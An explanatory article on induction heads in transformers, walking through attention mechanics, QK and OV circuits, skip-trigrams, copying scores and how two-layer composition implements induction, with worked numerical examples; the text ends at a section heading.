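# Induction heads as the first major target of transformer circuit analysis

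## Background: transformers, circuits and in-context learning

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. When a word or name appears again, the induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability that whatever followed it then will follow it again. This behaviour develops during training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which analysed models of one and two layers. Less than three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the same component may account for most of large models' ability to use earlier text to improve their predictions. Induction heads became the first major target of circuit analysis in transformers, the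 type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Circuit analysis means explaining a network's behaviour by tracing the computation through its parts.

### From tokens to probabilities

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers track progress with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. Lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

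*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The original model had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. GPT-3 and similar models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". Each position in a decoder can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones, because otherwise the model could read the token it is supposed to predict.

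A transformer first looks up the embedding of each token in its input. Every token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, which in GPT-3 is a vector of 12,288 numbers. Attention alone does not depend on word order, so the original design adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at each position that every component reads from and adds to.

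The components are arranged in layers, each containing a group of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network). An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, while an MLP processes each position separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, or more than 9,000 heads. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

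In a transformer, only attention heads carry information across positions, so any influence an earlier word has on the current prediction must pass through at least one of them.

A head works with three vectors at each position, which it obtains by multiplying the residual stream by three matrices of weights. The query represents what would be relevant to the current position. The key represents what a position has to offer for matching, and the value holds the information that will move if the match succeeds. The head takes the dot product of the current query with the key at every position so far, which gives a large score where the two vectors point in similar directions. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights. Scores of 3, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so a modest lead in score takes nearly all the attention. Finally the head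 adds up the values in those proportions. For the token at position *i*, with *j* and *l* running over the positions up to and including *i*:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, *α* is the attention weight, and *d_k* is the length of a key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √*d_k* because they suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a range where training has little effect.

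One more matrix maps the output *o* back into the residual stream. In the original presentation, the model stacks the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that this is equivalent to each head separately adding its own contribution to the stream. Their description lets a researcher study a single head as a unit. It also separates where a head attends, which depends on queries and keys, from what the head passes on, which depends on values and the output matrix.

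### Mechanistic interpretability and the Distill circuits

Interpretability is the study of why neural networks produce the outputs they do. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, tries to recover the computation behind those outputs. Elhage and colleagues compared it to reconstructing human-readable source code from a compiled binary.

Researchers developed the approach on an image-recognition network, InceptionV1, in a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one at a time, as Distill's editors noted. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a single neuron, or a combination of neurons in one layer, that typically responds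 to some nameable property of the input.

Their clearest example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each tuned to a different orientation. Each receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When Olah and colleagues laid out the weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights traced a curve, so the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up along that path. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibited the later neuron along the same path. The team then set weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the artificial neurons behaved much like the trained ones. Tests like this were the programme's basis for claiming to be empirical science, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights change.

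Olah and colleagues also proposed that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called universality, but they conceded that their evidence was anecdotal. They reported that neurons with several unrelated meanings were a serious obstacle. One such neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them represents twenty-five possible relations at once.

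In transformer research, a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. These components are often larger than neurons and are frequently attention heads.

### Earlier studies of attention heads

Researchers had examined attention heads before 2021, mostly in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of BERT's 144 heads as a grammatical classifier without further training. For a given word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. One head matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for guessing a word at a fixed distance. Another matched determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7%. No head did well at grammar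 as a whole; the best reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word to the right. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialized in individual relations but none that did well across all of them. Clark and colleagues also found four heads that put more than half their attention on the previous token, a type that later turned out to be one of the two kinds of head involved in induction.

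These studies measured where attention goes, but attention can go to a token without affecting the model's predictions. In BERT's middle layers, over half of the attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text segment. Clark and colleagues estimated that, from the fifth layer on, changing this attention would change BERT's predictions very little. They suspected that a head attends to the separator when its own function does not apply. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT and similarly cautioned that, in a model with many layers, the patterns of individual heads "do not provide a full picture".

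Some earlier work intervened on attention heads as well as observing them. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed heads from the encoder of an English-to-Russian translation model and found that removing 38 of the 48 lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by just 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest attended to neighbouring words or to grammatically related ones. This is good evidence about which heads matter, but it doesn't explain how a head comes to attend where it does, or what effect the information has after it arrives.

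Elhage and colleagues took up those remaining questions. They said their work differed from earlier studies in its goal, which was "an end-to-end mechanistic account" from the input tokens through the weights to the logits. They also studied models that predict the next token, as GPT-3 does, but the models were unrealistically simple, with at most two layers and no MLP layers.

### GPT-3 and the case for language models

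The Distill work had shown what patient reverse engineering could do for a vision model, but the most striking advances had since moved to language. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any comparable predecessor. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, yet with some worked examples in the prompt it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80.2%. A version with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit sums right. Memorisation explained little of GPT-3's accuracy, since a search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

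Elhage and colleagues saw this open-endedness as a safety problem. Developers and users were still discovering abilities, some of them harmful, years after a large model had finished training, and nobody had tried to do for language models what the Distill group had tried to do for InceptionV1. The ability to pick up a task from a prompt especially needed explaining. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* pointed out that learning from the prompt ought not to be possible, because a model's weights change only during training.

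### Two senses of in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text in its context, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, and the difference matters for every claim about induction heads.

The first measure is few-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved examples, typically 10 to 100, then one unsolved case, and counted correct answers. In one test, the model had to recover a word written with a random symbol or space between each pair of letters. It recovered about 8% of the words with no examples, 45% with one, and 67% with 100. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns such a task on the spot or recognises something familiar from training.

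The second measure, which needs no task, is the loss at each position in a text. Kaplan and colleagues recorded it for ordinary text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. Later tokens were easier to predict, and the loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the distance from the start cut it by about the same fraction. They could not say whether this came from the statistics of language or from something about transformers. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar curve for video, frame by frame, but not for images, where the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. The shape of the curve therefore depends at least partly on the data.

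The two measures can diverge. The end of a news article is easier to predict than its beginning partly because the language, topic and names are established by then, but using that information is not the same as learning a task from examples. Few-shot accuracy depends on which tasks the researcher chooses. Olsson and colleagues therefore used loss, and built their in-context learning score from the loss at one early and one late token. They acknowledged that a general fall in loss does not isolate any particular behaviour. Evidence that induction heads lower the loss along a document therefore does not necessarily show that they let a model do arithmetic or translate from examples.

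An induction head follows the rule [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. If token A appeared earlier with token B directly after it, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model never saw in training, and two attention heads in different layers are enough to implement it. Olsson and colleagues illustrated it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Here A is "cat" and B is "sat", and once "sat" has been added, the same rule favours "on".

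## What a one-layer attention-only model can do

Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could study and added one layer at a time. Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two layers, which makes the one-layer model a useful baseline. It can already use earlier text, mostly by copying.

### Removing the MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues simplified their models mainly by training them without MLP layers. An MLP is non-linear, so its response to a sum of inputs differs from the sum of its responses to each input, and researchers cannot trace the separate contributions through it. The team acknowledged that leaving out MLPs was drastic, since they hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

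They also left out biases and layer normalisation, and considered these omissions superficial. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. A model can produce the same effect without biases by keeping one coordinate of the residual stream fixed at 1 and storing the constants in the weights that read it. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Neighbouring weights can absorb most of its effect, but not a scaling factor that varies with the input.

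Without MLPs, the softmax inside each attention head is the only non-linear step between the input tokens and the logits. Everything else is addition or multiplication by a fixed matrix, so a researcher can multiply the weight matrices along a path through the model to get a single matrix that relates tokens to tokens. Each entry in this matrix corresponds to a particular pair of tokens, whereas a single weight in a neural network usually means little on its own.

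### From zero layers to one

The shortest route involves no attention. A zero-layer model looks up the embedding of the current token and converts it straight into logits:

$$\text{logits} = W_U W_E\, t$$

Here *t* is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the current token and 0 everywhere else. *W_E* is the embedding matrix, and *W_U*, the unembedding matrix, produces the logits. Nothing from earlier positions reaches the prediction, so the model can learn only bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow any given token. For example, "Barack" should raise the logit for "Obama". The unembedding does not reverse the embedding, despite its name, since every token would then predict its own repetition.

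With one attention layer, the logits at position *i* become

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

where *α* is the attention weight, now labelled by head *h*, and *W_OV* is the product of the head's output and value matrices. The model embeds, attends and unembeds in sequence, which makes the computation a product of three factors. Multiplying out that product gives a sum with a separate term for each route from the input to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The direct path is the zero-layer model again, except that it now only has to supply the bigram statistics that the heads leave out. Each head adds one term of its own, so a layer with 12 heads gives 13 terms in all.

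The attention weights come from a different product. Leaving aside position and a constant scaling factor, the score that the token at *i* gives to the token at *j* is

$$s^h_{ij} = t_i^\top\, W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\, t_j$$

where *W_QK* combines the query and key matrices. In these models, position affects only queries and keys, so it can change where a head attends but not what the head passes on.

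Two tables therefore describe each head, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, *W_E*ᵀ*W_QK* *W_E*, contains the score with which any current token attends to any earlier one. The OV circuit, *W_U* *W_OV* *W_E*, contains how much attending to a given token changes each logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, although the head generates them all through a bottleneck of often only 64 or 128 dimensions.

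Elhage and colleagues used a thought experiment to justify studying the tables separately. They run the model on a text, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. The softmax then has no further effect, so the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions, one along the direct path and one from each position through each head. The sum holds only for that text, because replacing a token generally changes the attention weights.

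Researchers still divide heads into QK and OV halves. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the QK half as already legible, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV half as opaque, because a value vector's coordinates may not correspond to anything a person can name. A one-layer attention-only model avoids this difficulty because its value vectors come directly from token embeddings and its head outputs go directly to the logits.

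### Skip-trigrams

An entry in the QK circuit and an entry in the OV circuit together describe a pattern of three tokens. For example, if the QK entry makes "in" attend to "keep", and the OV entry makes attending to "keep" raise the logit of "mind", then the head makes "mind" more likely after "in" whenever "keep" occurred earlier. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram and write it as [source] ... [destination][out]. The destination is the current token, and any number of tokens may separate it from the source. They describe a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models.

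Many of the largest entries make sense only with outside knowledge. If "Israel" occurred earlier, the token "K" makes "nes" more likely to come next, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. If "lambda" occurred earlier, a dollar sign followed by a backslash makes "lambda" more likely, because those characters introduce a mathematical symbol in the typesetting language LaTeX.

Other entries reflect how a tokenizer splits words. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph or a quotation it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in such words. When the current token is "R", they attend back to the complete " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". A few heads attend mostly by relative position rather than token identity, for instance to the current or previous token.

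This way of reading weights also works in at least one model that is not attention-only. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examined a single-layer model of simple children's stories with a bilinear MLP, which is designed to make interactions between pairs of inputs easy to read from the weights. Among skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head involved a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

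### The "keep ... in mind" error

The division into two circuits also causes a predictable kind of mistake. For a source *a*, a destination *b* and an output *c*, the effect of a head has the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

The factor *f₁* is how strongly *b* attends to *a*, and *f₂* is how much attending to *a* raises the logit of *c*. Neither factor depends on both *b* and *c*, so the head cannot tailor the continuation *c* to the current token *b*.

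Elhage and colleagues illustrated the problem with "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.4. Suppose also that full attention to "keep" would raise the logit of "mind" by 4 and that of "bay" by 3. The head then makes these additions:

| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
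| "in" | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 1.6 | 1.2 |

After "at", the head favours the wrong word. Changing the numbers to fix this would make the head favour the wrong word after "in", because the ratio between the columns is the same in both rows. A head that raises both correct phrases must also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

Other parts of the model can compensate to some extent. The direct path could lower the probability of "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, including one about ships in a bay. Separate heads could each handle one phrase, but a layer has far fewer heads than English has phrases. Elhage and colleagues thought the model probably did better overall by accepting the error, and they often found others like it. They did not measure how much these errors add to the loss. The errors are trivial, but the weights alone were enough to predict a failure that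 would baffle someone who saw only the model's outputs.

*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes the error to ordinary attention comparing tokens in pairs. It proposes a variant with a term for three tokens at once, which could score "keep", "in" and "mind" together.

### How much of the model copies

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV circuits make an attended token raise its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Their QK circuits direct attention to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, so the model repeats words from the text where they would fit, as it does with "lambda" in the LaTeX example. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as a very primitive form of in-context learning.

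To detect copying without reading billions of entries, they looked at the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. If *M* is the matrix, an eigenvector *v* is a combination of tokens that *M* only rescales, so that *Mv* = *λv*, and the scaling factor *λ* is its eigenvalue. When *λ* is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of that same combination. An eigenvector might contrast plural words with singular ones, for example, so that words in each group raise their own group and lower the other. A random matrix should have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure, so a strong lean towards positive ones is evidence of copying. The summary score is

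$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

A score of 1 means that all the eigenvalues are positive, and a score near 0 means that the positive and negative ones balance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying significantly, and direct inspection of the weights supported this. Olsson and colleagues later compared the score with a separate test of what heads do when the model runs, and found that the two correlated well in small attention-only models.

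A high score does not guarantee that every token copies itself. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, X and Y, and this OV circuit, in which the left column contains the effects of attending to X and the right column the effects of attending to Y:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the score is a perfect 1. But attending to X lowers X's own logit by 1 and raises Y's by 2. The eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries, here −1 and 5, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues warned of such cases. They also examined the diagonal entries and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These checks suggested copying too, but the researchers considered none of the measures a fully reliable definition of it. In slightly larger models, some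 heads carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words. This is copying in a looser sense, and a test for individual tokens could miss it.

The score also weights eigenvalues by size rather than counting them, so eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 give 0.54 even though three of the four are negative. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of hallucination in models that answer from retrieved documents, judged that finding the eigenvalues would take too much computation for large models and estimated the proportion of positive ones from the sum of the diagonal. A few large entries can dominate that sum in the same way.

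The OV circuit can also reveal the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analysed a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. When the head attended strongly to a token in web text, that token was among the 10 it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. The weights therefore described the head's behaviour on real text well, but the calculation had to include the model's first MLP layer, which alters the embeddings before they reach the head.

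### Where the skip-trigram description fails

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. Attention heads therefore differ from a simple ensemble of skip-trigrams, in which each earlier token would contribute to the logits independently of the rest of the text. Buck Shlegeris raised this objection to the skip-trigram description in 2023, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) built on it.

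A language with just four strings is enough to demonstrate the problem: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. After Q, the model must predict T or F. Knowing only that the string began with A leaves T and F equally likely, and so does knowing only that the second token was C. The answer depends on the combination. Skip-trigrams can only add a contribution from one token to a contribution from the other. If *s*(A,C) is the resulting lead of T over F after A and C, then

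$$s(A,C) + s(B,D) = s(A,D) + s(B,C)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Correct predictions need the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can solve the task, however large it is.

Two attention heads can solve it, for example with these attention scores from Q:

| Token | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
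|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | none | 10 | none |
| B | 10 | none | −10 | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −10 | none | −10 | none |

If the string begins with B, head 1 puts over 99.99% of its attention on B and contributes almost nothing, which suppresses the predictions it would make from other tokens. If the string begins with A, head 1 attends to C or D and makes the correct answer more likely. Head 2 does the same with A and B swapped.

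*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that a single attention-only layer needs exactly *k* heads to determine whether *k* binary inputs contain an odd number of ones. The four strings are the two-input case, so one head is not enough, whatever the model's width or numerical precision. With one head, the lead of T over F is a sum of separate terms for each token, divided by the softmax denominator. The denominator is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of the lead, and the head runs into the same contradiction as the skip-trigrams. With two heads, putting both fractions over a common denominator produces products of a term from one token and a term from the other, which let the model respond to the combination.

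Training can also produce heads that rely on competition for attention. Adhikari trained small models to complete sequences such as "John Mary John" with the name that appeared only once, using six names and 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with a single head split its probability about equally between the two names, while a model with two heads was always correct. If skip-trigrams can depend on position, they could solve this task, with one head copying the first two names and the other subtracting the third, although Adhikari considered it beyond them.

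The attention pattern is better evidence. Adhikari reported that the second head attended to the last name and to whichever of the first two appeared only once. In a single layer, the score for a name at a given position cannot depend on the other names, so any such shift in attention must come from competition in the softmax. However, these models were trained only on this task, so they do not show how much a language model depends on the same effect.

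The QK and OV tables remain correct despite the objection. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that attention depends, through the softmax, on every token up to the current one. A QK entry measures how strongly a skip-trigram competes for attention, and a researcher who accounts for this competition can still calculate the model's output. But it is a mistake to interpret entries in isolation. In head 1, B has a high attention score but no effect on any logit, so a list of skip-trigrams would omit it even though half the head's correct behaviour depends on it. To know which such interactions matter in practice, a researcher also needs to know which tokens tend to occur together.

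Competition for attention also limits the effect of repeating a token. If three tokens have attention scores of 3, 0 and 0, the first receives 91% of the attention. Replacing one of the others with a second copy of the first raises the two copies' combined share to only 98%. If skip-trigrams acted independently, the second copy would double the contribution.

Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They thought the algorithm was no longer mysterious, but the tables held far too much for anyone to keep in mind. The regression comparison is imperfect because a regression adds up independent contributions and an attention head does not.

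### What one-layer copying cannot do

A one-layer model can repeat words that fit, but it has no general way to use what followed a word earlier in the same text. Suppose that a story introduces Alice Moore and Bob Reed and then mentions "Alice" again. Both surnames are plausible after a first name, so a copying head may attend to both and make both more likely. Apart from any effect of position, the attention score from "Alice" to "Moore" is a fixed entry in the QK circuit, learned from other texts. It would be the same if the story had introduced Alice Reed and Bob Moore, because there is no earlier layer to add information about the preceding word to the key at "Moore". Heads that complete "R" with "alph" avoid this problem only because the spelling is the same in every text.

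In the induction heads task, a model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can do this on every input only if the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to the input length. This holds even if an MLP follows the attention layer.

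In the proof, Alice has a list of bits and Bob knows which one the model must retrieve. A single attention layer combines the text through sums, so Alice can reduce her list to a few totals for each head and send them to Bob, who completes the calculation to get the bit. Because Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, the totals must have enough room to preserve the entire list. A two-layer transformer can do the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text.

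The theorem describes how model size must grow with text length, and it does not rule out induction in short texts. Multiplying 12 heads by a width of 768 and 16 bits per number gives about 147,000, far more than the number of tokens in a typical article. Training is another obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cited experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers were difficult to train on the task, while two-layer transformers could learn it.

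With a second layer, a head's keys can include information written by first-layer heads, which is called K-composition. The key at "Moore" can then encode that "Alice" came before it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this to several tokens, with a two-layer construction that attends to positions whose preceding tokens match the most recent ones.

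## How two attention heads make an induction head

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads read a residual stream to which first-layer heads have already added information. Elhage and colleagues called this interaction composition. Without composition, a two-layer attention-only model would amount to a one-layer model with twice as many heads, which could hold more skip-trigrams but could not perform any new kind of computation.

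### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's queries and changes what the current position matches. In K-composition, it feeds into the keys and changes which queries each position matches. In V-composition, it feeds into the values and changes the information the later head passes on. Adhikari later used this division to cut individual routes between the layers of a small model and test which ones the model needed.

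Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, while V-composition combines two movements of information into one. If one head copies information from position 3 to position 5, and a later head copies it from 5 to 9, together they copy it from 3 to 9. Elhage and colleagues called such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, each the product of the two heads' corresponding matrices. For instance, two previous-token heads in sequence would fetch information from two tokens back.

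A model with 12 heads in each of two layers has 144 of these pairs, but they contributed little in the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed. The researchers recorded every attention pattern, reran the model with the patterns frozen, and limited how many heads information could pass through on its way to the logits. Raising the limit from one head to two lowered the loss only slightly. Because the patterns stayed fixed, this test could not measure Q- or K-composition, which work by changing the patterns.

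### The algorithm, step by step

Induction heads in these models depend on K-composition. For example, the text "Mr Dursley was Durs" starts with a special START token, and "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The current token is the second "urs", and the model should predict "ley".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "ley" it attends to "urs" and writes a version of "urs" into the residual stream, so the position now holds information about both tokens. These must be stored differently, or a position that contains "urs" would be indistinguishable to a later head from one that follows "urs". Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper that the previous-token head's OV matrix copies the information into a new subspace, a separate set of directions in the residual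 stream. The induction head's QK matrix then translates it back into the ordinary token embedding for comparison.

In the second layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token, "urs". Its key at each earlier position comes from what the previous-token head wrote there, so the key at "ley" encodes "urs" and matches the query. The first "urs" is the same token as the current one, but its key encodes "D", so it does not match. This one-place shift in the keys makes the head attend to the token after the earlier occurrence.

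Suppose that the match gives a score of 5 and every other position scores 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | START | Mr | D | urs | ley | was | D | urs |
| Token before it | none | START | Mr | D | urs | ley | was | D |
| Score from the final "urs" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.955 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

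The softmax gives "ley" a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 7} \approx 0.955$$

In the last step, the induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token by reading it and raising its logit. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the identity of "ley" hardly affects whether the head attends there, but determines what the head then predicts.

If full attention to "ley" would raise the logit of "ley" by 4, the head adds 0.955 × 4, or about 3.8. Adding 3.8 to a logit multiplies the odds of that token by about 46. If the rest of the model gave "ley" a probability of 1%, and the other logits stay the same, the head raises it to about 32% and cuts the loss from 4.6 nats to 1.2. A second induction head with the same effect would raise the probability to about 95%. The model that Elhage and colleagues analysed had several induction heads, all fed by the same previous-token head.

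A score of 5 is enough only because the text is short. These models can read 2,048 tokens, and with 2,047 competing positions the same match would receive less than 7% of the attention. To keep 95.5%, it would need a score of about 10.7. The required score grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a head that works throughout a long document has to score matches well above other positions.

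An attention head has to attend somewhere even when nothing matches. If all its scores were 0, it would spread its attention evenly and copy a little of every token. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads instead attend to the START token in such cases and do nothing. They therefore weighted their attention plots by the size of the value vector at each position. Positions that a head attends to only because nothing matches have small value vectors, so they appear faint.

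The previous-token head is easy to misjudge from its attention pattern alone, because the pattern is unremarkable and doesn't show that another head uses its output. Elhage and colleagues suggested that gradient-based methods, which estimate an input's importance from the effect of a tiny change, might also miss the head. In the example, raising the match score from 5 to 5.1 increases the attention on "ley" by only about 0.004, because the softmax is already close to its limit. Judging by the gradient, the first "urs" would therefore seem to hardly matter, although there would be no match without it.

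### The induction term in the QK circuit

In a one-layer model, the score between two positions comes from a single table of token pairs. In the second layer, the query and the key are each a sum of the token's own embedding and the output of every first-layer head. With 12 first-layer heads, each sum has 13 parts, and multiplying them out gives 169 terms for every second-layer head. The basic form of induction uses just one:

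$$\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$$

The tensor product symbol, ⊗, keeps three operations separate. The left factor describes how information moved between positions before it reached the query. Here it is the identity, Id, so no information moved and the query describes the current token. The middle factor does the same for the key. *A* is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, *h₋₁*, so the key at each position describes the token before it. The right factor, *W*, compares the two tokens. If it gives high scores to identical tokens, it is a matching matrix, the QK counterpart of a copying matrix.

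For a current position *i* and an earlier position *j*, the term contributes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k \le j} A^{h_{-1}}_{jk}\; t_i^\top W\, t_k \;\approx\; t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

The superscripts mark the weights of the induction head and the previous-token head. The approximation is exact if the previous-token head puts all its attention one place back. *W* has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, like the tables for the one-layer model, but its entries mean something different. The entry for "urs" and "urs", which is 5 in the example, is the score that a current "urs" gives to any position preceded by "urs".

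Other terms allow longer matches. In *A*^(*h₋₁*) ⊗ *A*^(*h₋₂*) ⊗ *W*, where *h₋₂* is a head that attends two places back, the query comes from the token before the current one and the key comes from the token two places before the attended position. When the attended token is "ley", both are "D". Elhage and colleagues saw some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose.

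The terms also imply that matching should work differently in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides. The position being predicted contains only a mask, which gives no information about the hidden token, so the query has to come from a neighbouring token, just as the key does. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined six such models and found that a first-layer head that attends to the neighbour supplied both sides of the match. The term that combines the two contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Some of these induction heads use the previous token and others use the next one. The copying was less exact than the matching. Over the whole vocabulary, one head's OV circuit made the copied token its top prediction for only about one in five tokens.

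### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

Before any attention layer has run, the position at "ley" contains no information about "urs", and the final position contains none about "ley". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the task needs two layers, one to create the shared information and another to use it.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two heads are also sufficient, since a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs can implement the basic induction head. In this construction, the first head needs only relative position, while the second needs only to compare content. Training produced much the same division in a model with nine heads per layer, trained on the synthetic task of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026). Its first-layer heads came to attend to the previous token, and its second-layer heads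 to the token after the earlier match.

The same gap explains the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues, who proved that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the text to perform induction. The inputs in their proof alternate between markers and data bits and end with a question mark. One marker is also a question mark, and the correct output is the data bit after it. In a single layer, the keys and values of the data bits do not depend on which marker is the question mark, so each head weights the data bits in the same proportions wherever that marker is.

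A second layer avoids this problem. The first layer can add each marker to the data bit after it, which gives the marked bit a distinctive key. A head in the second layer can then select that bit without averaging in the rest. The limit applies to ordinary attention, but Olsson and colleagues also built models that include the shift by design, mixing each key with the previous position's key.

### A second route through position embeddings

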